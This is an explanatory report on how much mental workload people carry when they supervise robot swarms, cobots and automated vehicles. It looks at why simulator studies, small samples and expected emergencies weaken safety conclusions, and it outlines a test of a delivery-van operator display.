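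According to Oregon State University, the commander selects a prepared "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and makes small adjustments. She doesn't steer the vehicles, so the play is a better unit for the fan-out formula than the vehicle. If a play takes 30 seconds to set up and keeps a group of 20 vehicles busy for five minutes, the formula gives 1 + 300/30 = 11 groups, or 220 vehicles. These invented numbers show how a commander could handle a large swarm without attending to each robot.

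In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but "just for a few minutes at a time". They still completed their missions, often in difficult heat and wind. ZME Science reports that the peaks often came when commanders had to devise new tactics or reconsider who should do what, and had less to do with the number of robots.

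These peaks could mean that people can tolerate short periods of overload, or that the threshold was too low. Without an agreed threshold for overload, the estimates can't show which explanation is right. The commanders were also trained, and a swarm can complete its mission after losing several vehicles, whereas a driverless taxi company can't ignore even one stranded car if it is blocking an ambulance.

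### Watching for hazards on the ground and in the air

A supervisor may also have to watch different kinds of vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff monitored either a simulated car or drone. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled the hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones converged from about 50 metres away. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

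They did this with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. The vest buzzed at a point that corresponded to the direction of each hazard. For the drone, buzzes on the chest or abdomen also showed whether a hazard was above or below. Afterwards, people rated their situation awareness and their workload. The workload scores are on a shorter scale than the usual 0 to 100:

| | Screens | Vest | Both |
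|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, ground | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, air | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, air | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Monitoring the drone was more demanding, probably because hazards could come from 14 positions on three levels instead of eight on one. The vest significantly raised people's ratings of their own awareness, with or without the screens, and did not significantly change their workload.

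The awareness score partly measures workload, though, because it adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation is. With only screens, the score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. The demand ratings alone would have lowered it by 5.6 points, and differences in the other two ratings almost cancelled each other out. The lower score therefore adds little information about awareness beyond what the workload ratings already showed.

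People felt more aware with the screens switched off, which is also odd. The vest pointed only to real hazards and never missed one, while people using the screens had to search four camera views. In practice, a vest can signal only what the vehicle's sensors detect, and an operator without a picture can't notice what the sensors miss.

Wang and colleagues report how aware people felt but not how accurately they identified the hazards, so the vest may have improved their confidence more than their knowledge. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest increase in workload. Touch cues look promising for operators whose eyes are busy, as multiple resource theory would predict. But each trial lasted seconds and contained an announced hazard, so the experiment didn't test long, uneventful periods of monitoring.

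### Speed, distance and pace beside a cobot

A cobot's movements affect the mental workload of a worker beside it, even if she doesn't control it. In *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Pereira, Arruda and colleagues, 2026), 25 people checked the expiry dates on cans and put them in order for a robot to collect. The arm moved at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 metres a second, and people placed the cans either within elbow reach or at arm's length. Each of the six combinations lasted about two minutes.

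Rated workload was significantly higher at the fastest speed than at the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People also made more mistakes with the dates or the order as speed increased. Distance alone had no significant effect, although the highest ratings came when the robot was both fast and close. Forehead sensors detected more brain activity during the task than at rest, but activity differed little between the six versions.

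Other studies also link faster robot movement to higher workload. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of cobots. In one, Koppenborg and colleagues found higher workload and anxiety when a virtual robot moved at 1.4 metres a second instead of 0.75. The review suggests that keeping the arm below 0.5 metres a second could reduce stress.

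It's less clear why speed matters. An arm takes 3.3 seconds to carry a can one metre at the slowest speed in the Pereira experiment and 1.1 seconds at the fastest. The worker may be uneasy about the fast arm, or she may have less time to read the next date. Engineers could tell these effects apart by making a fast arm pause between movements, so that the pace of work matches that of a slow arm. If the pauses remove the extra load, the factory can add them and keep the arm moving at full speed.

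Studies of distance from the robot have produced conflicting results, perhaps because researchers mean different things by "near". Bassi and colleagues describe an experiment by Arai and colleagues in which people showed stronger stress responses in the skin when the robot was 1 metre away than when it was 1.5 or 2 metres away. Both distances in Pereira's study were within arm's reach, so even the "far" condition was close.

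Predictability also seems to reduce workload. *Mental Workload and Human-Robot Interaction in Collaborative Tasks* (Carissoli, Negri and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the main influences on workload, along with the robot's motion, its communication with the worker and how the task is organised. In a study that Bassi and colleagues describe, people reported the lowest workload when the robot signalled its intentions through movement. But in another study, by Dehais and colleagues, the motion that people found hardest to read was also the fastest, so its effect on stress could have come from its speed or from being hard to read.

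Two studies in the review also found lower workload or stress when workers could adjust the robot's speed. Messeri and colleagues found the highest stress when the robot's pace was set only to raise productivity. However, people who can adjust the speed may choose a slower one, which could explain the benefit. To test whether control itself helps, researchers could run the robot at one person's chosen speeds for a second person who can't change them.

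### Why the results are mixed

The evidence is mixed on whether cobots make work mentally easier. Of the studies Bassi and colleagues describe, one found lower mental workload with a cobot than at a manual workstation, while another found no significant effect except on time demand. One found no greater load with a cobot than with a human partner, and another found more stress. Antwi and colleagues report that in construction, people working alone or with other people generally had a higher workload than those working with robots.

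Some of these results only appear to conflict. A cobot that fetches the right part saves the worker from searching, whereas one that the worker has to watch may take more attention than it saves. Comparing work with a cobot to working alone is also different from comparing it to working with a skilled colleague. Researchers sometimes measure stress and sometimes workload, which don't always rise together.

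Small samples also make it hard to interpret studies that find no difference. Of the 23 studies that Carissoli and colleagues reviewed, 12 had fewer than 20 participants. If workload scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, a study comparing two groups of 20 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points, but would often miss one of 10. A non-significant result from such a study therefore doesn't rule out a 10-point difference.

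All but two of the 46 studies in the 2025 review took place in laboratories, and only 61 of the 1,031 participants were identified as workers. Half the participants had no stated occupation, and most of the rest were students or researchers. A newcomer may find a cobot distracting, and is more likely to be overloaded than underloaded. An experienced worker may hardly notice the cobot and may be underloaded, which a brief trial is unlikely to reveal.

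### Does higher workload lead to injuries?

The most direct evidence here links a faster robot to higher workload and more mistakes, but the mistakes in the Pereira experiment were misplaced cans and misread dates, and nobody reached into the arm's path at the wrong moment. The collisions in the nuclear simulation are closer to near misses, but they were virtual, and their number did not rise and fall with the workload ratings.

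The 2025 cobot review covers stress, anxiety and workload but reports no results on injuries. Antwi and colleagues open their review with the 1,075 deaths in US construction in 2023. That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show how many deaths involved robots or overloaded workers.

Short experiments can't fill this gap because they are unlikely to include an injury. Pereira's 25 participants spent a total of about five hours with the moving robot. Even at an alarming rate of one injury per 1,000 hours, the chance of one occurring in that time would be about 0.5%. Cobots also have sensors and limits on their force that reduce the harm from contact, so a worker's lapse may only make the arm stop.

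Factories could record those stops as near misses. If a factory alternated between two arm speeds from week to week, it could compare the stops with workers' ratings and mistakes. It should count stops per 1,000 robot movements as well as per hour, because a faster arm makes more movements in an hour and gives workers more chances to get in its way.

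## Why these interfaces are hard to test with people

Suppose each of a company's automated delivery vans has a safety operator who watches the road and takes over when the software fails. The company's engineers have designed a new display that marks every object the software has detected, and they want to know whether operators will miss fewer failures with it. In a typical experiment, 24 people supervise the van in a driving simulator, using the old display and the new one for 20 minutes each. They face four emergencies in each drive and fill in NASA-TLX afterwards.

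Nobody crashes, and the average workload score is 10 points lower with the new display, a statistically significant difference. The experiment is weak evidence for the engineers' conclusion that the new display is safer, though they could be right.

### Who takes part

A company that can't spare its operators may test an interface on students instead. Many researchers also recruit students. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) had 24 participants, mostly students and academics, a number chosen because it was feasible. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a simulator study, had 30 participants with an average age under 25, who were paid $10 each.

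A student test participant hasn't spent weeks watching the software drive correctly, so she hasn't learned to expect an uneventful trip, as the operator in the Tempe crash probably had. She may watch the road more closely than a professional would, but she has less practice at noticing when the software is about to fail. These differences have opposite effects on the number of failures she misses, so engineers can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

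The comparison between the two displays is more trustworthy than the number of misses, because the same students used both. It can still mislead if a display helps students and operators to different degrees. For example, marking every object might help a student who doesn't know what the software can detect, but clutter the view of an operator who does.

The effect of experience is hard to predict. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants familiar with automated vehicles reported less workload than the others when they chose to take over, but not significantly less when the car required it.

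### What happens in the session

Twenty minutes is probably too short for boredom to set in. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, compared people's driving after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation and found little difference. They point out that two earlier studies, which compared 10 minutes with an hour and 25 minutes with 50, found worse driving after the longer period.

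Participants may also arrive in better condition than people at work. In the cobot experiment with different arm speeds, Pereira and colleagues told participants to sleep well the night before and to avoid caffeine and smoking for three hours. This makes brain measurements cleaner, but on a real shift some workers are tired or have had coffee.

Emergencies in these experiments come too often to surprise the participants. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers faced four emergencies in about eight minutes. Some participants in *Your Interface, Your Control* could roughly predict when a takeover would come, even in the experiment with longer automated drives. He, DeGuzman and Donmez mention evidence that drivers steer more steadily after a takeover when the automation disengages on a regular schedule.

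Expectation can greatly affect response times. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Green, which found that drivers take twice as long to detect a completely unexpected event as an anticipated one. An operator who notices a stopped car after one second while waiting for an emergency might need two seconds on an ordinary day.

An emergency also changes how people behave afterwards. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, had 96 people drive a partly automated car on public roads and then on a closed track. Midway through the track session, either the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead. In later trials, the share of time people spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 8 points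 when they had a video to watch. They were also more likely to keep their hands on the wheel.

Only the first of the engineers' eight emergencies can therefore test an unsuspecting operator. Researchers usually counter practice effects by having half the participants start with each display. This helps with the workload ratings, but participants will still expect the later emergencies.

Novelty affects behaviour too. Several drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues did not brake for the slow vehicle, and reported that they wanted to "see what the car would do". An experienced operator is probably less curious. Novelty can also distort ratings in either direction. An unfamiliar display takes effort to learn, but participants who guess that the engineers designed it may rate it favourably.

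Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, so the harm *L* in the earlier inequality for when watching is worthwhile, *p* × *L* > *c*, is close to zero, and participants have little reason to watch. *Your Interface, Your Control* acknowledges that crashing has little effect on the driver, but argues that fast reactions showed people took the task seriously. This is only partly reassuring, since people also react fast in video games. On the other hand, being watched by an experimenter may make participants more careful than they would be alone.

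### Simulator, track or road

The engineers could move the experiment out of the simulator, but each setting has its own weakness:

| Setting | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Everyone meets the same emergency at the same moment | No danger, and the motion is simulated or missing |
| Test track | Real vehicle and forces, with a staged hazard | Little or no other traffic, and people know it is a test |
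| Public road | Real traffic and real consequences | Researchers can't stage a crash, and every drive is different |

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that simulators dominate research on takeovers. Simulators restrict what researchers can test. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the Delft team requested takeovers only on straight roads to reduce simulator sickness, so its results provide little evidence about taking over in a bend.

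Even response time is hard to define on public roads. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that there is often no clear moment from which to measure it. For example, a driver who sees a red light ahead may slow down before the car in front does, so it makes little sense to measure her response time to that car's brake lights.

Robot interfaces are also hard to test in realistic conditions, and a collapsed building is even harder to stage than a motorway emergency. *Robots in Crisis and Disaster Management* (Wilk-Jakubowski, Kaczmarski and Wilk-Jakubowski, 2026) reviewed 76 publications and found that researchers had tested many of the systems only in simulations, prototype demonstrations or short experiments.

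### A hidden person instead of the automation

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the automation. The method lets researchers test an interface before the automation exists or is safe enough for the public. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) describes several versions on real roads. In one, participants had a steering wheel that wasn't connected to anything, and in another, a large screen hid the driver.

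Pipkorn and colleagues used the method on a test track, where 17 Volvo employees followed another car to a mock road-work zone marked with cones. Whenever the "automation" was on, a driver in the back was steering the car with a second wheel. The participants knew someone was sitting there but thought it was a safety driver.

The main limitation of Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person (the "wizard") drives a car that appears to drive itself, is that the wizard drives like a human. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that these studies don't expose people to the behaviour of real automated vehicles. A wizard would not keep reclassifying a pedestrian, as the software did in the Tempe crash. Wizards can imitate software errors, but only those the researchers have thought of.

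Wizard-of-Oz studies are better at showing how people respond to a planned request than how they catch an unforeseen fault. On public roads, safety further limits which situations researchers can test. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) used a wizard in real traffic and, as its title indicates, covered only non-critical takeovers.

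### The same task in two settings

A few researchers have run the same task in a simulated setting and a real one:

| Task and measure | Simulated | Real | Real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control back from automation, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s | −1.48 s |
| Handing control to automation, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s | −1.02 s |
| Lane-position variability, average | 20.3 cm | 19.6 cm | −0.7 cm |
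| Delay in matching the speed of the car ahead, average | 2.29 s | 2.75 s | +0.46 s |
| NASA-TLX score when guarding buildings with robots, average | 58.3 | 69.6 | +11.3 |

*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a University of Southampton thesis, compares handovers by 26 drivers in a simulator with handovers by 12 in a Tesla on English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers received a voice and symbol prompt to take control or hand it over, which they were to follow only when they felt safe. Drivers on the road took control back about 32% faster than those in the simulator, but the two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

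The drivers on the road may have been faster because they perceived real danger, but there are other possible reasons. In the simulator, drivers had to press a touchscreen button, whereas in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a lever beside the wheel. Leaving the simulator also changed who could take part, since the road drivers had completed extra training required by the insurance and had used driver-assistance systems before.

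The thesis argues that the simulator is still valid for comparisons, partly because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97. But each set was sorted from fastest to slowest before the correlation was calculated, which almost guaranteed a high value because any two sorted lists rise together. Testing two interfaces in both settings and checking whether the same one performs better by a similar margin would provide better evidence.

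The car-following and lane-keeping results in the table come from *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* and are for drivers who took a placebo. Lane keeping was nearly the same in both settings, but drivers responded to the car ahead more slowly on the road, the reverse of the Southampton pattern. A 10-milligram dose of THC lengthened this delay by 0.95 seconds on the road but only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. The difference between the settings could be due to chance, but it shows how a simulator might miss an important effect.

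In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), participants protected computer servers from hackers and overheating with help from patrolling robots. Fourteen did this in real university buildings and 14 in an on-screen copy of those buildings, where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

Overall workload was higher in the real buildings by the last of three trials, though not significantly so across all three. The overall score doesn't show that people in the real buildings reported more physical demand but less mental demand than people at the screen.

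Performance did not differ significantly between the real buildings and the virtual version, but people worked differently. In the real buildings they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched its screens, while in the virtual version they tended to patrol. If Dallas and colleagues had been testing a new screen for the monitoring room, the virtual version would have understated how much people relied on it.

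Differences between separate studies are hard to interpret. On their test track, Pipkorn and colleagues found that peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high after automation as in manual driving. They cite one simulator study with a ratio of 1.7 and another with ratios of 2 to 3. Simulators may exaggerate the effect of automation, but the track ratios may also be lower because the drivers had practised in the cone zone and got their takeover request about five seconds before the zone came into view.

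The engineers can't apply a single correction to their simulator results. The Southampton times suggest that simulators make people look too slow, while Green's result suggests that expected emergencies make them look too fast. The two errors could cancel out or leave a large net error in either direction.

### What 24 people can show

When each person tries both displays, the size of the effect an experiment can detect depends on how much the difference between a person's two scores varies from person to person. With 24 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations of those differences. If that standard deviation is 18 points on the workload scale, the detectable difference is about 11 points.

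If the true difference is half as large, at 0.3 standard deviations (5.4 points), the experiment would detect it less than a third of the time. With 24 people, the observed difference has to be at least 0.42 standard deviations (about 7.6 points) to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true difference by at least 40%. The engineers' 10-point result might be exaggerated in this way. They would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

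Missed emergencies are a bigger problem, because there were none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all respond in time is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 12% and *n* at 24, the chance of seeing no misses is about 5%. No misses is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true miss rate of almost 12%. Since only half of the participants met their first emergency with the new display, only 12 people gave it a fair test. Zero misses among 12 people is compatible with a true miss rate of 22%.

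In one test, 24 participants handled 192 emergencies without a crash. This is weaker evidence of safety than 192 independent trials would be, because each participant faced several emergencies and was on guard after the first.

To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. If each trial needs a new person and half a day on a test track, 3,000 trials would take almost six years of weekdays.

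Comparing the displays is just as difficult. With 12 people per display, if nobody missed the emergency with the new one, at least five would have to miss it with the old one for the difference to be statistically significant. A drop in the miss rate from 2% to 1% could prevent many crashes in a large fleet, but detecting it reliably would take about 2,300 people per display.

How researchers handle failed trials can matter as much as how many people they test. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, a collision ended the experiment and the researchers deleted the corresponding data. This might be reasonable when modelling how drivers successfully avoid an obstacle, but in a safety test it would remove the people who matter most, those who crashed. Sensor faults also shrink samples. Pereira and colleagues lost four of their 25 participants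 this way.

### Why lower workload isn't enough

Even a real 10-point drop in workload might not make the van safer. Operators could find the new display easier because they look for marks on the screen instead of searching the road. This works as long as the software detects everything. When it misses a pedestrian, no mark appears, and an operator who has stopped searching the road is less likely to see the pedestrian.

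Measures of attention have a similar weakness. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act, a problem that measuring gaze alone would have missed.

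Researchers could use workload as a proxy for safety if they showed, across many interfaces, that changes in workload predict changes in how often people miss failures. Dallas and colleagues found no significant link between workload and performance in either setting, but 14 people per setting is too few to rule one out.

Engineers also can't easily find the link between workload and safety in incident records. Operators don't normally wear sensors or rate their workload every few minutes, so there is usually no workload data to retrieve after a crash. The investigators in Tempe could reconstruct where the operator was looking, but not how much of her mental capacity the job took up.

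Even a workload score for each incident wouldn't show whether high workload raises the risk. Suppose 60% of a company's incidents happen when workload is high. If operators also spend 60% of their ordinary hours under high workload, the incident rate is no higher then than at other times. If they spend only 20% of their hours that way, the rate is six times as high as at other times. The company would need the same measurements from uneventful shifts, which it has even less reason to collect.

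### Deception, danger and body data

A realistic emergency has to be unexpected, so researchers can't tell participants everything beforehand. Not telling them when an emergency will happen is a mild deception if they have agreed to a test that may include one. Misleading them about who is driving is a greater one. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), an experimenter wearing a costume that made the driver's seat look empty drove past cyclists. In the first session, the researchers did not tell the cyclists that the car might seem driverless.

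Deceiving operators with a staged emergency is easier to justify when the truth would spoil the result, the danger is low, and the researchers explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data. It is also hard to repeat at the same company, because once operators hear about one staged emergency, they will expect another.

Protecting participants from danger can hide the outcome that researchers want to measure. Russell and colleagues put a safety driver with a second steering wheel in the back seat, and the experimenter stepped in if a participant had not reacted within six seconds of the start of the surprise, which happened 13 times. The researchers could record only that these drivers would have taken at least six seconds to react, not exactly how long they would have taken or whether they would have avoided a crash. The analysis allowed for these missing response times.

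If a manager asks an operator to wear a sensor that measures heart rate or brain activity, the operator may agree for fear that refusing would harm her career. The company could reduce this pressure by having an outside team recruit the operators, keep the individual recordings and report only group results, so that managers never learn who refused. In a depot with 10 operators, however, even group results can reveal information about individuals.

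### A test that would answer the question

The engineers should ask a narrower question: after a long, uneventful drive, do operators with the new display miss fewer obstacles that the software has failed to detect? The experiment by Victor and colleagues is a good starting point, because it put one conflict after half an hour of reliable automation. A stronger version for the delivery vans could work like this:

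1. Recruit working operators from several companies and assign each one to a display at random. Let them use it in a simulator for several sessions, with no emergencies, until the novelty has worn off.
2. Have each operator supervise a van on a test track for two hours, following another vehicle.
3. Stage one failure. The vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a soft dummy car, which the van does not brake for.
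4. Count a miss whenever the operator hits the dummy or the safety driver has to step in. Fix this rule in advance and delete nobody for missing.
5. Collect workload ratings and eye movements to help explain the result, but judge the display by the misses.

If 28% of operators miss the dummy with the old display, as in the earlier experiment, and 14% miss it with the new one, the engineers would need 132 operators per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To allow for faults and dropouts, they should recruit about 300 in total.

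The test would be expensive. Each operator needs about four hours at the track, including briefing and debriefing, so researchers with one van can test two a day and need 150 days for the experiment. Paying participants the $120 that Russell and colleagues paid for four hours would cost $36,000. If three staff cost $60 an hour each and the track, vehicles and insurance cost $5,000 a day, the total comes to about $1 million, excluding the training sessions. These staff and track prices are assumptions, but track time would probably be the largest cost at any realistic price.

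A cheaper simulator test should come first. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard course with 12 takeovers, where the driver must understand the traffic before choosing what to do. Drivers won't be surprised by every takeover, but the course could reveal a confusing symbol before the engineers pay for a test track.

Even the $1 million test covers only one kind of failure and can't detect rare misses. To detect those, the company could randomly install each display in half its vans. Reviewers who don't know which display was in use could then search the recordings for late responses to software failures. If late responses occur once per 1,000 hours with the old display and half as often with the new one, the company would need about 91,000 hours of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty vans, each driving 40 hours a week, would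 take about 45 weeks. The vans would be making deliveries anyway, so most of the extra cost would be the reviewers' time.
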